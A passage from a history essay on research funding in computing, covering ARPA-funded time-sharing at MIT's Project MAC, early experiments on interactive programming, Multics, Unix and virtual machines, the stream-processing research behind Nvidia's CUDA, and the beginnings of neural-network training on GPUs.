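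Fano was apparently reluctant, but he wrote the proposal between Thanksgiving and New Year, reusing the report of MIT's stalled planning committee. MIT submitted it on 1 January 1963. The dean of engineering told his secretary to file it under "FF", for "Fano's Folly". ARPA authorised the money on 1 March, and the Office of Naval Research awarded $2,220,000 on its behalf. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a history by MIT students, notes that bodies such as the National Science Foundation were then supporting research programmes with tens of thousands of dollars.

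The Project MAC proposal set three broad goals. The first was to develop a computer system that many people could use easily and independently, and that would keep evolving to suit them. The second was to explore how computers could help research and education, and the third was to train people both inside and outside MIT. None specified a military application or a product.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had conditions of his own. He wanted the proposal to be "a statesmanly work" because this was his first big contract and many people in Washington would read it. It had to cover time-sharing, interactive computing, graphics and artificial intelligence, and he wanted assurance that good people would do the work. MIT could choose the individual projects, although he would have been very unhappy to lose Cyrus Levinthal's interactive models of protein molecules, because he needed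 dramatic examples. He gave other researchers closer attention. If someone capable could not see why a proposal needed milestones, Licklider practically wrote the proposal for him.

Fano called the venture a project because professors would not have joined a new laboratory if that meant leaving their old ones. MAC stood for Multiple Access Computing to the people building time-sharing systems and for Machine Aided Cognition to the artificial intelligence researchers. Each group got about a third of the resources, and the last third went to other departments' use of the machines.

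Project MAC opened in July 1963 with a six-week summer study that Licklider had suggested. Fifty-seven researchers from universities, government and industry came to MIT and used terminals there to work on CTSS and a new time-sharing system at SDC. They wrote a few memoranda but no report. Fano explained that they had no significant new conclusion to present and that "no formal report was expected". He called the study a great "get acquainted party" and thought it had done just what Licklider intended. Project MAC also hired at least three of the visitors, including Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the conversation program ELIZA.

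Project MAC's own copy of CTSS was running by November 1963. Three years later, users had written about half of the system's commands, and by 1966–67 it had about 350 users.

### The price of a funder with a vision

Wesley Clark had designed the TX-2, a computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and had first shown Licklider what working directly with a machine was like. Clark thought of interaction as one person in full control of the computer, making heavy use of a display screen. Ivan Sutherland used the TX-2 this way for Sketchpad, a 1963 program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. Licklider greatly admired the program. Time-shared computers of the early 1960s could not redraw pictures for many people at once, and mostly offered them typewriters. Clark raised this objection at MIT in 1960 but lost the argument.

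The objection was directly relevant to ARPA's task, since a commander following a battle needs a display. Licklider argued that time-sharing was economical because many programmers could share a computer that none of them could afford alone. But he and Clark had written in a 1962 paper that cost mattered less in critical military systems, and that it was "no longer wholly uneconomic" for one person to think at a medium-sized computer. His case for time-sharing makes more sense as a step towards thinking centres, which needed many people working on one store of information.

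Licklider's preference for time-sharing hindered Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse. Engelbart had asked to build an interactive workstation around a local computer at the Stanford Research Institute in northern California. Licklider funded him well, but told him to connect a display to SDC's computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, and to work through a time-sharing system that SDC had not finished. Engelbart later called the first year "very unproductive". He blamed "various reasons" of the sort that pioneers often meet, so the remote machine may not have been the only cause.

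SDC had not wanted to build that system. Its staff were studying ways to improve batch processing on the Q-32, a giant computer designed for air defence, and Licklider hated to see it used that way. He hired Edward Fredkin's small firm to promote the Cambridge view at SDC, and backed Jules Schwartz, an SDC programmer who turned the Q-32 into a time-sharing computer. The work went well, but Licklider admitted that he was "cheating a little bit", because SDC's people "had every right to have their own vision".

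Even so, the programme was less uniform than the count of eight organisations out of nine suggests. Licklider could remember only three contracts for building time-sharing systems, at MIT, SDC and Berkeley. Four of the nine organisations also received money for artificial intelligence. When Licklider left in 1964, he chose Sutherland to succeed him, and Sutherland made graphics a priority.

### Testing whether it helped

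IPTO also paid for the first controlled test of its central claim. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) reported two experiments at SDC. In the first, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations typed at a terminal and one to find the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Half of them debugged the algebra program on-line, at a terminal of the time-shared Q-32, and the maze program under simulated batch conditions, handing a written request to the staff and waiting two hours for the results. The other half did the reverse.

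| Average per programmer | Algebra, on-line | Algebra, batch | Maze, on-line | Maze, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent debugging | 34.5 | 50.2 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Seconds of processor time | 1,266 | 907 | 229 | 191 |

On-line programmers finished both problems sooner but used more processor time. Individual times varied so widely that a plain comparison of debugging hours showed no statistically significant difference. Sackman and colleagues then took square roots to reduce the influence of extreme values and adjusted for each person's coding skill. This gave a difference in debugging hours that would arise by chance about one time in forty. The difference in processor time was not significant in any of their analyses.

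The debugging hours also included the two-hour waits. On-line programmers spent 15.7 fewer hours debugging the algebra problem and 8.3 fewer on the maze, equal to about eight and four waits. A programmer who could do other work while waiting would have lost much less, and batch systems with faster service might have closed the gap.

The second experiment gives some reason to doubt that waiting fully explained the advantage of interactive use. The 1968 journal version by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, describes nine trainees who solved two easier problems. In the non-interactive condition, they had to leave the system after every attempted run and queue for a terminal, usually for minutes. Interactive use still saved more time than the queues took up and, unlike in the first experiment, also saved processor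 time. However, the evidence is weak. The abstract calls the results of both experiments statistically significant, but the difference in the trainees' debugging hours could have arisen by chance about one time in eight.

Butler Lampson, who was helping to build Berkeley's time-sharing system, thought the sample was too small and the spread too large for the results to be more than a rough indication. His 1967 paper, *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, responded to a separate paper on the first experiment. It also complained that the Q-32 was a poor example of interactive computing. Correcting one line meant recompiling the whole program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal, whereas a well-designed system needed about ten seconds. Users also had to repair their programs using numerical memory addresses. The experiment may therefore have understated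 what good time-sharing could do.

Lampson also gave prices: about $350 for an hour of computer time and at least $10 for an hour of a programmer's. At those rates, the algebra program cost about $468 to debug on-line and $590 in batch. The on-line programmers used $35 more of computer time but saved $157 of their own. Advocates of time-sharing likewise argued that the programmers' time saved was worth more than the extra computer time, but this holds only if programmers could do nothing useful while waiting for batch results.

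The experiment became famous for the differences it found between programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. According to the blog Shape of Code, the ratio became a popular measure of how much programmers differ after the 1968 article. But the slowest and fastest times were picked from all twelve people, so the ratio mixes on-line with batch work. A few of them may also have used a different programming language.

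### Multics, Unix and virtual machines

By the time these results appeared, Project MAC had committed itself to Multics, a much bigger successor to CTSS. CTSS ran on an ageing machine, could take only limited additional memory, and could not run continuously. Multics was supposed to fix all of this. In August 1964 Project MAC chose General Electric to supply the computer, and Bell Telephone Laboratories joined three months later.

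Multics took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as planned. In 1968 ARPA appointed a review committee, which people expected to recommend cancellation, but Fredkin was on it and successfully argued for continuing. Bell Labs withdrew in April 1969. MIT opened Multics to all its computing customers that October, and Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer business, announced it as a product in 1973. It ran at more than 80 sites, the last of which closed in 2000. Van Vleck cites an estimate that ARPA spent about $25 million on Project MAC as a whole between 1963 and 1970.

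Multics had its greatest influence through people who had left it. Just after Bell Labs withdrew from the ARPA-funded project, Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and some colleagues at the Labs began a much smaller time-sharing system, Unix, which ARPA had not asked for. They kept several ideas from Multics, including files arranged in a tree of directories and a command interpreter that runs as an ordinary program. Unix spread through universities in the 1970s, and the operating systems of most smartphones and web servers now descend from it or imitate it.

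Virtual machines came from IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center, which was in the same building as Project MAC. Robert Creasy, who had worked on CTSS, led its effort to give every user what looked like a complete IBM computer. The method extended the protection that CTSS already used. A control program ran each user's entire operating system as an ordinary program, intercepted its attempts to use a disk or printer, and carried them out on the user's share of the real equipment. Different users could therefore run different operating systems on one machine, and a crash in one did not bring down the rest. IBM began selling virtual machines widely in 1972 with VM/370.

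### The computer utility

In a 1961 lecture at MIT, McCarthy had predicted that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system, and that it could become the basis of an important new industry. For about fifteen years he seemed to be right. By 1965 most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems, and in the later 1960s firms such as Tymshare and General Electric sold computing by the hour to customers with a terminal and a telephone line.

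The time-sharing industry depended on large computers being far cheaper per user than small ones. In 1967 Robert Taylor, the third director of IPTO, still defended time-sharing by arguing that a shared machine gave each user more power and storage than he could afford alone. Licklider's group at BBN had already noticed that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling roughly every two years. An IBM 709 cost $3 million in 1957. At that rate, the same power would have cost about $3,000 in 1977, when the first mass-market personal computers went on sale. In 1988 Licklider compared BBN's time-shared PDP-1 to a portable computer from Radio Shack.

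Personal computers also gave people what Clark had wanted, a screen and a processor that nobody else could slow down. Commercial time-sharing shrank during the 1980s. Even MIT, working with IBM and DEC, spent that decade building a campus network of thousands of separate computers, and it shut down its own Multics system in 1988.

The idea returned as cloud computing. In 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual machines by the hour, each a share of a computer in one of its data centres. Sharing paid for much the same reason as in 1959, because most customers leave a machine idle most of the time. McCarthy was right that people would buy computing as they used it and that this would become an important industry. He did not foresee that the customers would also own powerful computers. The providers are also mostly competing private firms, unlike the telephone monopoly he took as his model.

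### Blue-sky research or one official's plan

Researchers at MIT chose time-sharing themselves and had demonstrated it almost a year before Licklider took office. Licklider said that he had expected to stay for only a year, so he had to support work already under way and help to finish it. He chose much more of the work at SDC and in Engelbart's laboratory. The programme was blue-sky research at MIT because the leaders there already agreed with him, but it came close to directed research in places where people did not.

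Licklider was flexible about applications but strict about method. He did "not feel much pressure to make a military case for anything", though he thought he would have had to be more specific had he stayed longer. He refused one official's request to link 24 Pentagon databases to a terminal, because most of them were built for batch processing and converting them would have cost millions. The immediate military benefit was modest. His own office got a terminal only in his last few days there. Under Sutherland, generals and admirals came regularly to try it, and Sutherland had to put it in a one-person room because admirals would not touch the keys while junior officers were watching.

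Licklider's early writings show that he foresaw a great deal. By 1960 he had described networked centres with shared stores of information, and in a memo of April 1963 he addressed the researchers he funded as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". Simson Garfinkel, a historian of the project, called it a great "unanticipated" discovery that people sharing a computer would use it to communicate with each other. In 1988 Licklider recalled having wanted communication to be a theme of MIT's proposal, but by then electronic mail was familiar. He had noticed that hardware was getting cheaper, but still built his programme around large shared machines.

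Time-sharing would probably have spread without Licklider. John Kemeny, Thomas Kurtz and their students built a popular system at Dartmouth College with National Science Foundation support, and it was running in 1964. Simple commercial systems also first appeared outside ARPA's circle. It is harder to imagine anyone else paying for Multics, which nearly lost its funding even at ARPA. Without Multics, Unix would not exist in the form we know. Computer science also had little recognition then, and Jerome Wiesner, a future president of MIT, fell asleep when his friend Fano tried to explain it to him. ARPA's money gave its scattered researchers a common field.

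## GPUs: the graphics and stream-processing research behind CUDA

ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, also paid for much of the early research behind graphics processing units, but this time a company completed the work. In November 2006 Nvidia released a $599 gaming card and announced CUDA, a system for programming such cards in a slightly extended version of the C programming language. Scientists could then run simulations on a chip whose main market was video games.

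People explain the origins of GPU computing in two ways. William Dally and Pat Hanrahan argue in *Communications of the ACM* that government-funded academic research "directly led to the development of GPU computing". Dally led Stanford's work on stream processing and later became Nvidia's chief scientist, and Hanrahan's Stanford group produced the programming language that came before CUDA. In the industry's account, gamers paid for the chips, graphics companies competed on speed, and Nvidia spent years and a great deal of money on CUDA before many people wanted it.

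### What a GPU does differently

A CPU has to finish one sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. Its designers therefore give most of the chip to supporting hardware, such as caches, which hold recently used data, and circuits that guess which instruction will come next. *Programmable Stream Processors* (Kapasi, Rixner and colleagues, 2003) reports that on Intel's Itanium 2, the arithmetic units and their registers, which hold the numbers they work on, took up only 6.5% of the chip.

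A GPU has to finish a huge number of small, independent jobs. The order in which pixels are finished doesn't matter, as long as the whole picture is ready in time. Designers can therefore leave out most of the circuits that predict what a program will do next and fill the space with arithmetic units. They also need fewer control circuits because groups of units carry out the same instruction on different data. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, where a thread is one copy of the program handling one piece of data. While one group waits for memory, the chip runs another whose data has arrived.

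Some programs run poorly on this design. If half the threads in a group take one branch of an "if" statement and half take the other, the chip has to run both branches in turn, with half the group idle each time. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before gains nothing from a hundred arithmetic units.

By the early 2000s, the GPU was much faster than the CPU at work that suited it. A chapter in *GPU Gems*, a programming guide from Nvidia, compares the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra graphics card with a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The Pentium could in theory do about 6 billion multiplications a second, while the card reached more than 20 billion. The card could also move 25.3 gigabytes a second to and from memory, against about 6 for the Pentium.

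### From a fixed pipeline to programmable shaders

This GPU design comes from the way computers draw 3D scenes. A game describes each object as a mesh of triangles. For every frame, the graphics chip multiplies the coordinates of each triangle's corners by a 4 × 4 matrix to find where they would appear to the viewer. It cuts off anything outside the view, finds the pixels that each triangle covers, and calculates a colour for each of those pixels. It keeps the colour only if no nearer triangle covers the same spot. Engineers built the formulas for all these stages into the circuits of early graphics chips. Programmers could supply the triangles, lights and surface images but could not change the calculation, so this arrangement became known as the fixed-function pipeline.

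James Clark put the first stages of the pipeline on a chip at Stanford around 1980. His Geometry Engine multiplied coordinates by matrices, trimmed shapes to the edges of the view and scaled the result to fit the screen. About a dozen copies of the chip were connected in a row, each doing one part of the job. DARPA paid for the work through a programme that helped university researchers design their own chips, some years before its more goal-driven Strategic Computing Initiative. Clark then left to found Silicon Graphics, which sold expensive workstations to engineers and film studios. Kurt Akeley was on the founding team in 1982 and stayed for almost 20 years, according to ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Kurt Akeley and Pat Hanrahan*. He also did pioneering work on OpenGL, which became a standard way for programs to send drawing commands to graphics hardware. Former Silicon Graphics engineers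 later founded 3dfx, which made some of the first popular 3D cards for PC gamers, and ArtX, which Nvidia's rival ATI bought in 2000.

In the early 1980s, Henry Fuchs, John Poulton and their colleagues at the University of North Carolina began building the Pixel-Planes machines, which gave every pixel on the screen its own tiny processor. DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded the work. The edge of a triangle is a straight line, and for any straight line there are numbers A, B and C that make Ax + By + C positive on one side and negative on the other. For the line x + y = 10, the expression x + y − 10 is −3 at the point (3, 4) and 4 at the point (8, 6). The machine sent A, B and C for each edge to all the processors, which calculated their own values simultaneously. After three edges, the signs showed which pixels lay inside the triangle. One processor per pixel was far too expensive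 for a home computer, but graphics chips still test triangle edges with this formula.

Shaders came from the film industry. In the late 1980s Hanrahan led the design of RenderMan at Pixar, the animation company. RenderMan included a small language for writing shaders, short programs that calculate the colour of one point on a surface from its position, the direction it faces and the light that reaches it. A shader for wood might work out how far the point is from the centre of an imaginary trunk, and use the distance to choose between light and dark rings. Pixar's computers could spend hours on a single frame, so its artists could use complicated shaders. Pixar wanted better pictures to sell, so RenderMan came from neither government funding nor blue-sky research.

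In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let programmers replace two stages of the graphics pipeline with short programs, one run on every triangle corner and the other on every pixel. The abstract of a lecture on the origins of GPU computing, in SC19's *2019 IEEE Seymour Cray Computer Engineering Award* (2019), describes this as "real programming", though with a primitive model. The first pixel programs had four instructions, or perhaps eight, according to The Next Platform, but the chip ran them on a million pixels sixty times a second. At eight instructions per pixel, that is 480 million instructions a second.

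Programmers had to write these shaders in low-level code that differed from one maker's chip to another's. In 2001 Hanrahan, by then at Stanford, published a real-time shading language with Kekoa Proudfoot, William Mark and Svetoslav Tzvetkov. The programmer wrote one shader, and the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, split it into work to do once per group of triangles, once per corner and once per pixel. Mark went on to Nvidia and led the design of Cg, short for "C for graphics", which resembled Microsoft's HLSL. A survey, *Parallel Programming Models for Heterogeneous Many-Cores* (2020), notes that neither language offered a clean way to write programs for anything except graphics.

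### Streams, kernels and the cost of moving data

Before turning to stream processing, Dally had worked on DARPA-funded experimental parallel machines at Caltech and MIT. Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* dates his first work on stream processing to 1995 at MIT. He moved to Stanford soon afterwards and continued the work there.

His group started from the fact that arithmetic had come to use much less energy than moving data across a chip. *Merrimac* (Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2003) gave figures for the chips of the day. One 64-bit multiplication or addition took about 50 picojoules. Moving the three numbers involved across the chip on long wires took about 1,000 picojoules, but moving them from storage right beside the arithmetic unit took only about 10. More than 200 arithmetic units would fit on a chip that cost under $100 to make, but a conventional processor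 could not keep that many supplied with data.

In stream processing, the programmer divides a calculation into kernels, which are small functions, and streams, the sequences of similar items that flow through them. Kapasi and colleagues use a video encoder as an example. Its first kernel takes in a stream of image squares, each 16 pixels by 16, and turns each square into six smaller blocks of brightness and colour values. The kernel does the same thing to every square, so the chip can work on many squares at once. The kernel can use only its input streams and cannot read from main memory. Another kernel then picks up its output without the data leaving the chip.

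Dally's group built a chip called Imagine to run such programs. It had 48 arithmetic units and three levels of storage: tiny local stores beside the units, a 128-kilobyte store that held streams between kernels, and off-chip memory. The groups of arithmetic units, including their local stores, took up 26% of the chip, four times the Itanium's share. When Imagine encoded video, the local stores handled 98.7% of data accesses, and 0.21% went to off-chip memory.

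The most useful measure of whether a program suits such a chip is its arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic it does for each number that moves to or from memory. For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each), because each of the million entries in the answer is a sum of 1,000 products. The two input matrices and the output matrix each hold a million numbers, so about three million numbers have to move, which makes about 333 multiply-adds per number. In general, multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds and moves 3n² numbers, a ratio of n/3, so larger matrices suit the chip even better.

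The ratio assumes that all three matrices fit on the chip. Few chips of the time could hold them, so the usual remedy is to work in blocks. Suppose the chip can hold three 100-by-100 blocks. They contain 30,000 numbers, or 120 kilobytes at four bytes each, which would just have fit in Imagine's stream store. To produce one block of the answer, the chip loads ten pairs of input blocks, one pair at a time, multiplies each pair and adds up the products. Over the whole calculation it loads 20 million numbers and writes out one million.

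| Task, for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices | Additions or multiply-adds | Numbers moved | Arithmetic per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two matrices | 1 million | 3 million | 0.33 |
| Multiply a matrix by a vector | 1 million | about 1 million | 1 |
| Multiply two matrices, in blocks of 100 × 100 | 1 billion | 21 million | 48 |
| Multiply two matrices, all on the chip | 1 billion | 3 million | 333 |

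The GeForce FX 5900 could move 25.3 gigabytes a second, or about 6.3 billion four-byte numbers, so a program had to do at least three multiplications per number to keep the arithmetic units busy. Adding matrices would have used about a tenth of the chip's arithmetic speed.

In 2004 Kayvon Fatahalian, Jeremy Sugerman and Hanrahan found that even nearly optimal GPU programs for multiplying matrices were much less efficient than good CPU programs, because the arithmetic units could not get numbers fast enough even from the GPU's own cache. High arithmetic intensity helps only if the chip has plenty of fast storage near its arithmetic units, and designers had little reason to provide it for games.

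### Merrimac and Brook

Merrimac, a supercomputer that Dally and Hanrahan planned to make from stream processors, was never built. Each processor would have had 64 multiply-add units and a top speed of 128 billion operations a second. The parts for one node, including memory and its share of the network, would have cost an estimated $718. The group tested the design on a simulator with three scientific programs, covering fluid flow, molecular motion, and a general method for solving physical equations on a mesh. The programs ran at 18% to 52% of the simulated processor's top speed, and fewer than 1.5% of data references left the chip. The fastest program reached 33.5 billion operations a second, which is 52% of 64 billion, so the simulated processor had half the top speed of the planned one.

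Ian Buck, one of Hanrahan's doctoral students, developed Brook, a programming language for Merrimac. It added streams and kernels to C, along with "reductions", which combine a whole stream into one value, such as its sum. Stanford made one version for Merrimac and another for ordinary graphics cards.

Scientists were already using graphics cards for calculations, but they had to express the work as drawing. A researcher stored an array of numbers as if it were a surface image, wrote the calculation as a pixel shader, and told the card to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each answer. The finished image held the results. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, Buck said that moving a program to a GPU at the time "required a PhD in computer graphics". Brook automatically translated kernels into shaders and streams into images.

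Programmers still had to work within the hardware's limits, some of which *N-Body Simulations on GPUs* (2007) lists for the chips it used. A shader could contain at most 512 instructions on ATI's chips and 1,024 on Nvidia's, and an Nvidia chip would stop after executing 65,535. A shader also could not choose where to write its result, because each copy could fill in only its own pixel.

Buck, Foley and colleagues at Stanford tested the Brook language on five tasks in *Brook for GPUs* (2004). The Brook programs ran about as fast as GPU code hand-written by experts, and up to seven times faster than the same tasks on a CPU. Two of the tasks, adding a multiple of one vector to another and multiplying a matrix by a vector, do very little arithmetic per number, so they mostly tested the graphics card's faster memory. The more important result was that programmers lost little speed by using a language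 without graphics concepts.

### How the ideas reached Nvidia

Dally likes to say of his students' careers that the way to transfer a technology is to put it in a student's head, and then "we ship the student". Gill (2025), in *The “Secret Sauce” of Silicon Valley*, reports the line from a talk Dally gave during Washington's 2025 budget season. According to Dally's timeline for the US National Science Board, in *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally, 2025), he consulted for Nvidia in 2003 on a chip with the internal name NV50, and Buck moved there in 2004. Buck, however, remembers joining in 2005, while finishing his doctorate, to start CUDA with one other engineer. Gill names John Nickolls, an Nvidia engineer, as CUDA's co-creator.

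NV50 went on sale as the G80, the chip in the GeForce 8800 GTX. Earlier PC graphics chips had separate processors for corners and for pixels, so a scene with many tiny triangles could overload the corner processors while the pixel processors had little to do. The G80 had 128 identical processors that could do either job. This made games run better and gave scientists one large pool of processors to program. Each processor could do one multiply-add per step at 1.35 billion steps a second, so together they could do up to 173 billion multiply-adds a second. The matrix example above would take about 6 milliseconds at that rate, though real programs run below the maximum.

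The G80 also removed the two worst obstacles for scientists. Threads could now write anywhere in memory and exchange data through a small, fast store on the chip, as the industry analyst Peddie (2026) describes in *8800 GTX laid AI computing foundation*. The programmer decides what goes into that store, much as an Imagine programmer did with the stream store.

In CUDA, a programmer writes a kernel in C and tells the chip to run it on, say, a million threads. Each thread has its own number, which it uses to pick the data to work on. To multiply matrices, thread 2,005 might calculate one entry of the answer from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. Nvidia released a test version of CUDA in February 2007 and the first full version in June.

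Dally and Hanrahan argue that stream-processing research led to CUDA, but Nvidia's engineers kept Brook's kernels and dropped the strict streams that had defined stream programming. Buck told Tom's Hardware that Brook had made programmers fit their algorithms to a limited pattern of memory access, whereas CUDA gave them a huge pool of threads that could read and write anywhere. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), he credited CUDA's success to changing C as little as possible, and said that inventing a new language "would have been the academic thing".

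Other companies could draw on the same research. ATI helped fund Brook, and its chip for the Xbox 360 game console already had identical, all-purpose processors in 2005. According to GraphicSpeak's *2007*, ATI announced a "Stream Computing Initiative" on 29 September 2006, before Nvidia announced CUDA, with test results that included a twenty-fold speed-up in a seismic study for the oil industry. Some of the Stanford researchers founded a company, PeakStream, to sell GPU programming tools. According to the IEEE Computer Society's history, the chipmaker AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, supported PeakStream but had other demands on its attention, and Google bought the firm in 2007.

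Comparing Nvidia with ATI is the best available test of the academic account. Both companies sponsored the work and could read the papers, but Nvidia ended up with the dominant system, so published research alone cannot explain the outcome. Nvidia's hiring of Buck and its willingness to keep paying may each explain part of it.

### The games market and the bill for CUDA

Nvidia began in 1993 in a crowded market. Gilbert and Rosenthal, hosts of the business-history podcast *Acquired*, count about 90 rival makers of graphics chips, all almost indistinguishable and earning thin margins. Nvidia's early engineers included veterans of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, so companies also trained some of the important engineers. The firm nearly failed after botching a chip for Sega's Dreamcast console. Hunt (2026), in *Nvidia credits Sega’s Dreamcast‑era investment for saving the company*, reports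 that Sega invested $5 million anyway.

Companies in this market had to keep releasing faster chips to survive, because gamers could see the difference on their screens. *The Graphics Card as a Stream Computer* (2003) observed that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs because designers could turn additional transistors directly into more arithmetic. In August 2004, Hanrahan pointed out in *Stream Programming Environments* that games were driving the GPU market, and that the result was a $50 parallel computer in every PC.

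The 8800 GTX was a complete card that sold for $599 and could reach about 346 billion operations a second, counting each multiply-add as two. The parts alone for a Merrimac node would have cost an estimated $718, for 128 billion operations a second. The comparison somewhat favors the card, which came three years after the Merrimac estimate, used 32-bit numbers instead of the more precise 64-bit numbers planned for Merrimac, and had less memory and no network. Still, Nvidia had an advantage over a supercomputer project because it could spread its design costs over a mass market.

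Dally knew about this problem and thought it manageable. In slides from October 2005, he estimated that a special processor for scientific computing would cost $10 million for the first chip and $200 for each one after that, which he argued was a small part of the price of a $100 million supercomputer (Dally, 2005). A year later, the G80 greatly weakened the case for a separate chip.

Gamers did not ask for CUDA, and few other customers did at first, but Nvidia put the extra circuits in all its GPUs anyway. "It cost the company billions", Buck said in 2026. "We didn't make money for 10 years". He was speaking for the company at a press event and did not say how he had worked out the cost, so the figures are rough. His account is plausible, because graphics sales kept Nvidia profitable in most of those years and could cover the expense. The policy had a large benefit that a separate scientific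 product would have lacked, because students could learn CUDA at home on ordinary gaming cards and laboratories could buy the same cards cheaply. *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia now counts more than 11 million people who build on CUDA and more than 1,000 software libraries.

The academic research explains why CUDA was well designed when it arrived. Its builders already knew that memory, not arithmetic, would be the bottleneck, and that scientists could write useful GPU programs without knowing graphics. The games market explains why the chips were fast, cheap and already on people's desks. ATI had the same market, and Nvidia's persistence explains much of its lead over ATI. Merrimac had excellent ideas but remained a simulation because it had no market. The graphics cards of 2003 had an enormous market, but only specialists used them for science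 because there was no good way to program them for it.

### Who chose, who paid and what they foresaw

Clark wanted faster graphics, and Dally wanted to stop chips from wasting energy on moving data. Buck chose to work on Brook as a doctoral student. Managers at Nvidia chose to make GPUs programmable in C and to keep funding the work.

Companies and government agencies both funded the research. The Stanford University Graphics Lab's *Sponsors* page lists IBM, Sony, ATI, Nvidia, DARPA and the Department of Energy as backers of Brook for GPUs, and Buck held an Nvidia fellowship. Merrimac's funding came partly from an Energy Department programme that supported simulation, which the department urgently needed because it had to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. DARPA paid through two projects on new kinds of chips. These funders had practical reasons for supporting the work, and their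 programmes had definite subjects, but neither agency's programme set out to turn gaming cards into scientific computers.

Communications of the ACM published Dally and Hanrahan's article in its *Special Issue* (2025), which presents its articles as examples of "federally funded, curiosity-driven research" that industry later turned into products. The issue appeared while the US government was cutting support for universities. That description doesn't quite fit the research behind CUDA. Stream processing fits Stokes's category of use-inspired research better, since Dally's group wanted both to understand a basic limit on computing and to build faster machines. Much of the work was loosely directed, but RenderMan and CUDA were commercial projects from the start.

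The researchers foresaw scientific computing on GPUs quite clearly. The 2003 Merrimac paper cited an Nvidia chip as evidence that cheap arithmetic was possible, and Brook was meant to make such chips useful for work other than graphics. Dally's 2005 slides show that they were less sure which machine would prevail. Buck later recalled that he had also expected gains in computer vision and AI, but this is weaker evidence because he said it after CUDA had come out.

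Hardly anyone outside this small group expected it. *Computational Physics on Graphics Processing Units* (2012) mentions the violent 1993 game DOOM and says "it was hard to imagine these games leading to any respectable science". Peddie thinks nobody at the G80's launch could have predicted that its largest later use would be training neural networks, because the commercial AI industry did not yet exist.

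## GPUs: how game hardware came to train neural networks

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying matrices, and GPUs were very good at that once scientists could program them. The training method was much older than the chips, but for most of its history only a small group of researchers with little funding thought it was promising.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output goes to the next layer. A network for reading handwritten digits might take in the brightness of 784 pixels and finish with ten units, one per digit. The unit with the highest output gives the answer.

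The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. For each training example, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a single unit with inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25 outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the correct answer is 1, the output is too low by 1, so the program raises each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and −0.05 and the output becomes 0.5, which halves the error.

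A weight in an early layer affects the output only through all the later layers, so its contribution to the error is harder to calculate. Back-propagation, the standard method, starts at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out each layer's error from the error of the layer after it. A single backward pass is enough to calculate how every weight should change.

Most of this arithmetic can be written as three matrix products. Let W hold a layer's weights, with a row for each unit, and let X hold the inputs, with a column for each training image. The product WX gives every unit's total for every image. On the way back, a matrix D holds how strongly the error depends on each of those totals. WᵀD, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, passes the error to the layer below, and DXᵀ gives the changes to the weights. For a layer with 1,000 units, 1,000 inputs and 100 images,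 each product takes 100 million multiply-adds, while the simple function runs only 100,000 times.

Processing many images at once also raises the arithmetic intensity. The table gives the best case for the product WX in the same layer.

| Images processed together | Multiply-adds | Numbers moved | Multiply-adds per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1.002 million | 1 |
| 10 | 10 million | 1.02 million | 10 |
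| 100 | 100 million | 1.2 million | 83 |

The chip has to fetch the million weights in every case, but with 100 images it uses each of them 100 times.

### The unfashionable years

By 2000 neural networks had gone out of fashion twice. Hinton's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, describe a sixty-year battle with researchers who thought intelligence meant manipulating symbols by logical rules. In the 1960s networks had only one layer of learned features, and symbolic AI displaced them. Back-propagation revived them in the 1980s, with a lot of hype and a few real applications. In the 1990s other machine-learning methods did better on the modest data sets of the time.

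The most important funder to stay with the idea was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that CIFAR made Hinton a fellow in its first programme in 1987, soon after he moved to Canada from the United States. Canada's research council for science and engineering also supported him. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a new CIFAR programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways.

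About fifteen people, including biologists and engineers, had made their case in a Vancouver hotel to Mel Silverman, the physician who recommended programmes to CIFAR. Most computer scientists thought the idea hopeless, but Silverman liked its ambition. CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years, which, if shared equally, was roughly $67,000 a year per person, not enough to run fifteen laboratories.

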